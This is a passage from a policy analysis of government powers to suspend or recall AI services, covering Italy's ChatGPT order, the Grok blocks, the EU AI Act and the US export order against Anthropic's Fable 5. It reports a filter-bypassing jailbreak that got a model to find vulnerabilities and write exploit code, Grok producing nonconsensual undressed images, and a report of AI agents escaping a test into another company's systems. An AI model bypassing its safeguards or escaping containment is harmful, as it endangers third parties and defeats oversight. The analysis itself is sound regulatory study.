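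The court reasoned that the Garante was no longer the right authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU when the Garante acted in 2023, so any national authority could act on its own territory. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had formally notified OpenAI of the charges.

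The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it sent to Ireland only those it considered continuing. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national data protection authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The court also thought it illogical to have to classify the breach before deciding which authority was competent.

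Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, think the court got this wrong. They think the Irish authority's competence comes from the Irish base, so it probably cannot punish conduct that ended before the base existed. If so, the ruling stops Italy from pursuing the case and leaves no other authority able to do so, and a company facing fines across Europe could escape them by opening an office in time. They suggest the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

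The gap, if there is one, affects punishment much more than emergency restraint, because the lead authority can certainly order a company to stop what it is doing now. The judgment also cites Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets other national authorities take urgent provisional measures on their own territory for up to three months. If Ireland had already been the lead authority in March 2023, the Garante could still have acted, but under a time limit that Article 58 does not impose.

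### Replika and DeepSeek

On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the Garante used the same urgent power against Luka, the American maker of Replika, citing risks to children and vulnerable people. Replika is a companion chatbot that can act as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Reaching terms took longer than in the ChatGPT case, and the Garante agreed to suspend the restriction only on 22 June, again on condition that the company brought its data processing into line with the law.

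In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and announced a further inquiry into how the company had trained its model. According to the EDPB's summary of the decision, the investigation confirmed the breaches alleged in the original order. An authority that stops a service on early evidence may turn out to be wrong, and in this case confirmation took two years. Luka challenged the fine in court.

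The Chinese company DeepSeek responded differently from OpenAI. Its chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and the Garante asked what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

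A limit on data processing works well against a company that wants to stay in the market, because the company will negotiate to have the limit lifted, but it is much weaker against one that denies being subject to the law. The order also does not reach people in Italy who run DeepSeek's published weights on their own computers, since the company processes none of their data.

### Three blocks of Grok

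Grok is available through its own app and website and inside X, Musk's social media platform. At the turn of 2026, users were asking it to undress people in photographs, and it often did. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines less than a week later.

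| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 January | 11 January | 15 or 16 January |
| Restored | From 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| Legal basis | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, on private operators of electronic systems | Content rules including section 233 of the communications law, which covers obscene material | Unclear; officials called it a temporary preventive measure |
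| What the company undertook | Written commitments on safeguards, limits to some features and incident response | Confirmation that it had put the required security measures in place | Removal of image-manipulation tools |

Indonesia's regulation requires operators to ensure that their systems do not contain or spread prohibited content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). The state news agency, ANTARA (2026), says the regulation gives the government broad authority to restrict platforms that fail to moderate such content or to cooperate. The Philippine telecoms regulator told internet providers to block Grok nationwide, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*.

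Malaysia came closest to a graded response. Its communications regulator sent notices to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January. The notices demanded effective technical and moderation safeguards (TechNode Global, 2026). The regulator restricted access only after judging the replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance" (Fortune, 2026). It also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings (The Sun Malaysia, *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot*). All of this took about a week. The regulator moved from a notice to a block because the companies responded poorly, not because a new kind of harm had appeared.

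The conditions for lifting the blocks varied much more than the problem that prompted them. In the Philippines, several agencies did a technical assessment of the image features before the government lifted its block, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes the developer's assurance that Grok would no longer use "any content manipulation". Malaysia lifted its restriction after a meeting with X, based on what Newswav's *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* calls "initial confirmations", and kept monitoring.

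Indonesia was still blocking Grok on 27 January while it waited for a written commitment, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) summarises the terms of that commitment. The block lasted about five days in the Philippines and 22 in Indonesia. The Philippines may have had better reason to be quick, since it had been promised that the tools would be removed altogether, but the length of each block seems to have depended mostly on how soon the company satisfied the officials.

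### The same images in Britain, the EU and California

Elsewhere, authorities investigated the same harm without blocking Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later and then sent it a cease-and-desist letter, which demands that a company stop but does not itself cut off a service. On 26 January, the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

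The images were no less harmful in the UK than in Indonesia, but Indonesia blocked Grok while the UK opened an investigation. Much of the difference comes from the law available to each government. Indonesia's ministry could order a block itself, and it uses that power often. The Star reports that it blocked more than 2.7 million items of online content in 2025, most of them related to gambling. Ofcom, the UK regulator, needs a court order to make internet providers cut off a service.

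The EU's Digital Services Act makes a block harder still. A national authority must first have exhausted its other powers and asked the company's management for a plan. It can then ask a court to restrict access if the breach has caused serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's life or safety. The restriction lasts four weeks and can be renewed. This power is properly graded, but using it would take far longer than the week Malaysia needed. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures more quickly. The EU's AI Act adds separate suspension powers.

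In 2023 every data protection authority in the EU had the same powers under Article 58 and knew the same facts about ChatGPT, but only Italy's stopped the service. The others worked through a joint task force. Some of the difference must come from how willing officials are to act early and take the blame if they are wrong.

Regulators don't always wait for a provider to fail to cooperate before blocking its system. Malaysia blocked Grok after its provider gave poor answers, and Italy acted against DeepSeek after what amounted to a refusal, but OpenAI lost its Italian users before the Garante had asked it any questions. The Garante's request for information is dated 4 April, five days after the order. That sequence would be easier to defend if the order had responded to a rapidly growing danger, but its four grounds had existed since ChatGPT's launch the previous November.

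### Blocking a service and limiting a feature

The harm in the Grok case came from one feature, image generation and editing, which xAI restricted on its own. Before the first block, xAI limited it to paying subscribers, Reuters reported. The following week, X said it would "geoblock" images of people in underwear, bikinis and similar clothing in places where making them is illegal, according to The Salem News. The subscriber limit probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace, but anyone willing to pay could still use the tool.

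Internet providers can usually see which service a customer connects to, but encryption hides what the customer does there. A government acting through internet providers can therefore block Grok entirely but cannot switch off only its image editing. The blocks also cut off people who used Grok to write or translate, while X, where many of the images circulated, stayed online. The blocks ended after the company promised measures better aimed at the problem. In effect, the governments used the blocks to obtain narrower restrictions that only the company could carry out.

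A power to order the narrow measure directly would have let ordinary users keep access. California's freeway ban on Waymo worked that way, and the GDPR also lets regulators limit only some processing. In Italy, the Garante extended its 2023 order to all data of people in the country because ChatGPT had no age check and so could not separate children from adults. A feature order works only if the provider can and will carry it out, so a regulator would probably still need the power to block a company like DeepSeek.

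### Getting round a block

National blocks are easy to evade. In April 2023, people in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, Hypertext reported at the time. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared Italian data on Google searches and on the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, with an estimate of what would have happened without the ban. It found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing restrictions. This doesn't mean that most users evaded the block, and those who did were probably more technically confident.

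Evasion did not much weaken the Italian order, because the order mainly affected OpenAI, which changed its practices to get its ordinary customers back. The victims' location matters more with Grok, because a user in any country can alter a photograph of a Malaysian woman and post the result on X. A national block keeps people in Malaysia from making such images unless they use a VPN, but it doesn't stop people abroad from making them. X's geoblock has the same weakness, since it depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture lives.

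## Suspension powers in force: the EU AI Act and the laws of Korea, Vietnam and China

Italy stopped ChatGPT with a privacy law, and Indonesia blocked Grok under its rules for online platforms. The EU, South Korea, Vietnam and China also have laws that specifically let officials stop AI services. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed procedure, but lawmakers have postponed much of it. In December 2026 officials could use the Act to take an app that makes fake nude pictures off the market, but probably not to stop a hiring system that marks women down.

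The AI Act is a product safety law that sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, and for AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Most chatbots and image generators only have to meet transparency rules. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

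### The recruiter, the retailer and the provider

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a software company puts a tool that ranks job applications on the EU market on 10 January 2028, when the duties for hiring systems will already apply. A Dutch retailer buys it. On Monday 6 March, a recruiter there notices that the tool ranks women below men with nearly identical CVs.

The recruiter can stop the tool at once. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. When a ranking tool stops, recruiters simply go back to reading applications themselves. An AI agent halfway through a series of payments is much harder to stop safely, and the article does not define a safe state.

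Article 26(5) then applies to the retailer as deployer. A deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that normal use may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The retailer does all this on 7 March. It does not need proof or permission, and a deployer that keeps using the system risks a fine. But the duty covers only the retailer's own use, so the tool keeps ranking applicants for every other customer. The article also sets no condition for resuming use.

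Only the provider can fix the tool for everyone. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system in breach of the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and inform its customers. Another company can take over the provider's duties, for instance by substantially modifying the system. In the example, the provider answers on 13 March that the rankings reflect years of experience, and leaves the tool on sale. Article 20 lets the provider choose the measure even though a severe one would cost it money, a weakness shared by Waymo's voluntary pause on freeways.

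### From an evaluation to a ban

The public part of the procedure starts with Article 79. According to the European Commission's web page *Article 79*, an authority must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk. The authority checks the system against every requirement of the Act. If fundamental rights are at risk, it also works with the bodies that protect them. In the example, the Dutch authority opens its evaluation on 20 March.

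The article sets no deadline for the evaluation, so suppose it takes two months. On 22 May the authority tells the provider that it has found unexamined bias in the training data, which would breach the Act's rules on data quality. Under the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority orders anything. The authority waits until 9 June, rejects the reply, and on 12 June orders the provider to bring the tool into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The deadline can be at most 15 working days, or less if other applicable EU product law sets a shorter limit. The Dutch authority allows the full 15, until 3 July.

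The provider retrains the tool, but the gap between men and women remains. On 4 July the authority moves to the "provisional measures" of Article 79(5), which allow it to prohibit or restrict the tool on its national market, withdraw it, or recall it. A prohibition or withdrawal would only stop new supply, so the authority orders a recall, which requires Dutch customers to stop using the tool. The next day the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states.

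The other member states and the Commission now have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified from 5 October, and authorities elsewhere in the EU must also take restrictive measures. If there is an objection, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the Dutch authority and the provider and to decide within six months of the notification, by 5 January 2029. Every member state must restrict the tool if the Commission finds the measure justified; otherwise, the Dutch authority must lift it. For uses that the Act bans outright, the two periods are 30 and 60 days.

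Nearly four months pass between the recruiter's discovery and the ban, and other employers keep using the tool throughout. The 15-working-day limit accounts for only three weeks of that. English detention law sets deadlines for the police, whereas the main deadline in Article 79 applies to the provider, and the authority has no deadline for its evaluation. Authorities can probably act faster in emergencies, because the 2019 regulation requires them to make sure that a product presenting a serious risk is withdrawn, recalled or banned, and lets them act before hearing the company if the matter is urgent. However, a biased ranking tool might not qualify as a serious risk under that regulation, and no authority has yet shown how the two laws would work together for AI.

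Three other articles cover variations on the same case:

- **Article 80** applies if the provider had wrongly classed the tool as not high-risk. The authority can then reclassify it and require compliance.
- **Article 82** applies if the tool met every requirement and still endangered people, perhaps because the bias appeared only among this retailer's applicants. The authority must still require the company to remove the risk, within a period it may set.
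- **Article 83** covers formal faults, such as a missing CE marking (the label by which a maker declares that a product meets EU rules) or absent technical documents. If the provider doesn't correct them, the authority must take proportionate measures, up to a ban or recall, whether or not the tool is dangerous.

The Seveso directive targets poor precautions, while Article 82 of the EU AI Act lets officials act on a danger that good precautions have missed. But an Article 82 order does not spread across the EU as readily as one against a system that breaches the Act. Perez points out that a justified measure against a system in breach binds every member state, whereas under Article 82 the Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified and may propose others.

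The EU AI Act grades its requirements by type of use but grades the measures against a faulty system much less. If a provider fails to correct a system, Article 79 allows anything from a partial restriction to a recall, and only the general EU principle of proportionality guides the choice.

### Who can use the stop function

Perez criticises the Act for giving no public authority any power over the stop function that it requires. Article 14 makes providers build the function, which the deployer's staff control. The market surveillance articles let officials decide whether a system may be sold, but neither these articles nor Article 14 refer to the other. In the example, the Dutch authority could not have told the retailer's competitors to press stop on 7 March.

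Perez acknowledges in a footnote that the definition of recall in Article 3(16) answers part of this criticism. It covers any measure aimed at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. An authority can therefore stop a system in operation by ordering a recall, without operating the stop function itself. It can also enforce the requirement to have a stop function. A high-risk system without a working one breaches Article 14, and that breach alone could support an order under Article 79 if the system presents a risk.

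The rest of the criticism is correct. A recall comes at the end of a procedure that may take months and is poorly suited to a precautionary pause. The Act requires deployers to suspend use of a system, but the measures it lists for authorities are prohibition, restriction, withdrawal and recall. In Article 79(5), "provisional" means that the measure is awaiting review by the rest of the EU, not that the system will return after a set time. The GDPR's temporary limit on data processing, which the Garante used against ChatGPT, is closer to a true suspension than any power the AI Act gives authorities.

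### Powers over general-purpose models

The hiring tool might well run on a language model from a different company. The European Commission alone enforces the rules for such models, mostly through its AI Office, and has been able to use its powers since 2 August 2026. It can require documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Article 93 then lets it request three kinds of measure:

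| Article 93(1) | What the Commission may request | Written trigger |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Steps to meet the provider's basic duties, such as documentation | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| (b) | Measures to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern |
| (c) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |

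The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests any measure, and can make the provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk binding. Oddly, the most severe measure has a vaguer trigger than the milder one listed before it. EU courts would presumably apply the principle of proportionality and ask why a restriction was not enough, but a company still cannot tell from Article 93 what would lead to a recall.

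The Commission makes "requests" under Article 93, but Article 101 backs them with fines. According to Perez, a provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. That is enough to make most firms that do business in Europe comply, but fines do not let the Commission cut off a model if the provider pays and still refuses, or has nothing in Europe to lose.

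The Act defines recall only for systems, so what it means to recall a model is also uncertain. A company that runs its model on its own servers can stop answering requests from Europe, but one that has published its model's weights can only take down the download page.

Some providers have promised to act without a request. Perez notes that signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are not acceptable. Under the code, those risks include humans losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Each signatory judges for itself what is acceptable, so the decision stays with the company, as it does under Article 20.

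### New powers for the AI Office

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It made the AI Office the only enforcer for two groups of AI systems, with some exceptions such as financial institutions' systems and AI in regulated products. The first group is systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT. The second is AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok probably belongs to both, since xAI built the model and Grok is part of X.

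For these systems the AI Office has all the powers of a national authority, including those in Article 79, and its procedure has some additional stages. It can ask for information by simple request, which a company may ignore, or require it by formal decision. It can inspect premises. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. If the company offers commitments, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. If the company breaks them, the office can reopen the case, fine the company, or charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

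Those daily payments would have helped the Garante enforce the two conditions still outstanding when ChatGPT returned to Italy. A daily charge keeps pressure on the provider after a service returns, without cutting off its users.

Centralising the power slows enforcement. A Dutch or Italian authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaching the Act can now only ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Unlike the GDPR, the amended Article 75 does not let national authorities take urgent measures of their own.

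### What applies in December 2026

The same amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The enforcement procedures kept their original start date of 2 August 2026, so the Act now has procedures for enforcing many duties that do not yet apply.

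| Provision | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14, 20 and 26 | Stop function; provider's correction; deployer's suspension | Not yet applicable. They start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Articles 79 and 81 | Evaluation, correction, ban or recall | Applicable, but mainly useful against banned uses and breaches of transparency rules |
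| Articles 80, 82 and 83 | Wrongly classified systems; compliant but risky systems; formal faults | Applicable on paper, but they depend on the postponed high-risk rules |
| Articles 75 to 75d | AI Office's powers over certain systems | Applicable, with the same gaps |
| Articles 93 and 101 | Restriction or recall of general-purpose models; fines | Applicable |

The law firm Cuatrecasas' guide *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places employment systems among those whose high-risk obligations start in December 2027. If a recruiter noticed bias in a hiring tool today, the market surveillance authority could evaluate the tool under Article 79 but would probably find no breach of the AI Act, because the data quality rules do not apply yet. It would have to leave the matter to those who enforce equality and data protection law.

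Even after the start date, the Act will cover high-risk systems that were already on the market only if their design then changes significantly (amended Article 111(2)). According to the preamble, selling a single unit in time also protects later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules, and outside Article 79 unless it involved a banned use, until its design changed significantly. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most companies update their software often, so many tools may lose the exemption within a few years. Until then, providers have a reason to avoid the thorough redesign that a biased tool might need.

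Lawmakers have just extended the power to stop banned uses of AI. Since 2 December 2026 the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaches the ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

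If Grok's January 2026 images appeared now, the AI Office could order xAI to bring the image tool into compliance within 15 working days, and restrict or recall it if xAI failed. The order would apply to one feature, unlike the blocks in Southeast Asia, but it would still be slower than Malaysia's response, which took a week.

No order to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI system or model under these provisions was publicly known as of early December 2026. The Commission has so far only requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, one set about the safety and security of models and another about copyright and training data. Arab48 notes that the requests are not a finding that any company broke the rules.

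Officials have started to mention the stronger measures. When a journalist asked on 11 September about OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test and entered another company's systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is doubtful that the Commission could do so quickly. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A scientific panel of 60 experts can advise them, but much of the evidence for a recall would have to come from the provider.

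### South Korea

South Korea has a power much closer to an emergency stop. Its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which lawmakers rewrote in 2020, lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" from whoever develops, uses or provides an AI service, if that is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency doesn't have to prove that a rule was broken or complete an evaluation.

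Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. The power could go unused, as the stop button on the Somerville escalator did.

The Korean law also doesn't require anyone to build a shutdown function. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish minimum protective measures, including one for emergency shutdown, and may recommend that companies adopt them. The EU, by contrast, requires a stop function but doesn't let officials use it. A company that runs its service on its own servers can usually switch it off, so the lack of a Korean requirement matters most for robots, industrial controls and agents, where a sudden stop can itself do damage.

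A second Korean law, the Framework Act on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires AI operators to manage risks and, for "high-impact" systems, to assign people to oversee them. If the minister investigates and finds a breach of these duties, he or she may order the company to end or correct it. Perez reads this as a power to end a violation, which may not require stopping the system, although a company without the required safeguards might have to suspend its service until they are in place. The fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which a large company could treat as a minor expense.

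The hypothetical hiring tool would not qualify for the emergency shutdown, because discrimination does not threaten life or body. The minister could act only through the slower procedure, after an investigation.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, divides the duties for stopping an AI system more completely than any other national law Perez found. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help remedy it. The responsible state agency can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act.

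The suspension power in this article applies only after something has gone wrong. An agency that discovered a dangerous flaw through testing would have no clear power under the article to suspend the system before the flaw hurt someone.

Companies whose systems were running before Vietnam's law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can have a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. For now, Vietnam can therefore act earlier against an old system than against a new one. This is odd, but safer than the EU's approach, which leaves many older systems out of regulators' reach.

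### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, set out the most clearly graded powers of the four regimes. If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn a provider or criticise it publicly, and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

Sanctions escalate mainly when the provider disobeys, as X and xAI did in Malaysia. This suits a regulator that wants compliance, and it gives a company a fair chance to fix problems. But regulators can act on an urgent danger only under "serious circumstances", and the Measures leave them to decide what that covers. Perez observes that the Chinese rules mainly serve to control information. Their triggers concern illegal content, which in China includes much political speech, so regulators can also use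 the powers that could stop a dangerous service to suspend a chatbot that gives unwelcome answers.

China's most exact thresholds apply to users. Under a 2024 technical document that officials use to assess generative AI services, providers are to suspend a user's access after the user enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in one day. No country has written rules this precise for the AI systems themselves.

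Newer rules for human-like chatbots, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026 and add a middle step. Regulators can suspend new registrations while existing users keep their access. If the provider refuses to make corrections, regulators can order it to stop the service. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service without waiting for an order, and must keep the records. Providers must also tell users before a service ends. People can become attached to a companion chatbot, and few rules on stopping AI systems address how a shutdown affects them.

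### The powers compared

The five elements that arrest law grades can also serve to compare these powers.

| Power | Trigger | Measure | Decision-maker | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI systems | A risk and a breach, after an evaluation | Correction, then restriction, ban, withdrawal or recall | National authority or AI Office | No end date | Other member states, the Commission and courts |
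| EU, general-purpose models | "Necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | No end date | EU Court of Justice |
| South Korea, emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | Shutdown | Head of any central agency | Not set | Company may refuse for good cause |
| South Korea, AI law of 2026 | A breach, after an investigation | Order to cease or correct | Minister of Science and ICT | Not set | None in the article |
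| Vietnam | A serious incident | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment | Responsible state agency | "Temporary", with no limit | None in the article |
| China, 2023 rules | A breach, then refusal to correct or serious circumstances | Warning, correction order, suspension | Responsible regulator | Not set | None in the article |

Companies may be able to appeal under general administrative law where the table shows no review.

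South Korea's emergency shutdown power best matches the measure to its trigger. It reserves an immediate stop for an imminent threat to life or body, much as *Tennessee v. Garner* reserved deadly force for a suspect who posed a serious danger. However, it gives officials no milder option. China and the EU offer several measures, and China sets an order for them, but officials in both would struggle to justify skipping steps in an emergency without relying on a vague phrase or another law.

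None of the six powers has the main protection in English detention law, which moves the decision to a more senior or more independent official as detention gets longer. The EU comes closest, because other governments and the Commission can review a national ban. That review mostly serves the single market by settling whether the ban should apply across the EU, and it does little for a provider that needs to know quickly whether the ban was justified.

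None of them lapses either. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national ban on an AI system extends to the rest of the EU if nobody objects within three months.

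## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no law like the EU's or South Korea's for stopping an AI system. When officials decided in June 2026 that a new model was dangerous, they used export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology to foreigners. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for everyone within five hours. The public version stayed offline for 19 days.

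### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safety filters and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted cyber-defenders.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got past its filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that officials heard of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed the findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient.

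The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June, both reported in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration had spent hours, starting early that day, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" it would not describe. On calls with senior officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

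Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., so the 90-minute deadline had come by phone, hours before any written order existed. The letter took effect immediately, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally.

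### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The Commerce Department usually regulates exports through a public list of controlled items. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce sends these letters without public consultation and does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The June letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

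Bloomberg, not the government, published the letter on 16 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad, moving it within or between foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The last of these is a "deemed export", because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals. Anthropic could apply for licences through a government website and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

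The rule on deemed exports, which covers foreign nationals inside the United States, meant that in practice the order cut off all users. If Commerce had restricted only people abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses and left most Americans connected. But an internet address doesn't distinguish a French student in Boston from an American one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it would also have needed to know each user's immigration status.

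Many people also use a model through software that their employer or another firm has built, without logging in to the model itself. The National Law Review says the restriction covered this kind of access, including through internal tools and AI agents. Anthropic may know which company sent a request but not which employee prompted it. Legion, a US company that makes tools for litigators, used Fable 5 and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada.

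Because penalties applied immediately, a complete shutdown was the only safe way to comply that evening. This may have been acceptable to officials, who had already demanded by phone that both models be taken down.

The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the model's weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault, and the order applied to those same researchers.

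### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials were worried about the abilities behind the filters. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable's filters could have used the same abilities.

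Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found only a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

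Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but there is little evidence on the other side because the administration has not disclosed a specific threat. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. Based on public information, the harm that Amazon demonstrated looks minor.

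Officials could not be sure of that on the first afternoon. A technique that exposes small flaws today may expose serious ones once somebody improves it. That possibility is a good reason for pausing for a few days while experts test the technique further, but a much weaker reason for an open-ended ban.

There was also no agreed scale for the danger. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's bypass would probably score low on the first measure but might score higher on effort, since Anthropic called the method simple.

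### The narrower measures

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that an export order might control: the model's weights, dangerous kinds of output, or any access at all. Commerce chose the broadest. These were some of the alternatives:

| Measure | Who would have kept access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline for repairing the filters | Everyone | The bypass stays open until the repair |
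| Stricter filtering of code-security requests | Everyone, for most tasks | Blocks harmless programming as well |
| A stop to Fable alone | Mythos partners | All ordinary users lose the model |
| A block on listed countries | Users elsewhere | Easy to evade with a VPN |
| A control on the weights alone | Ordinary users | Does nothing about the bypass |

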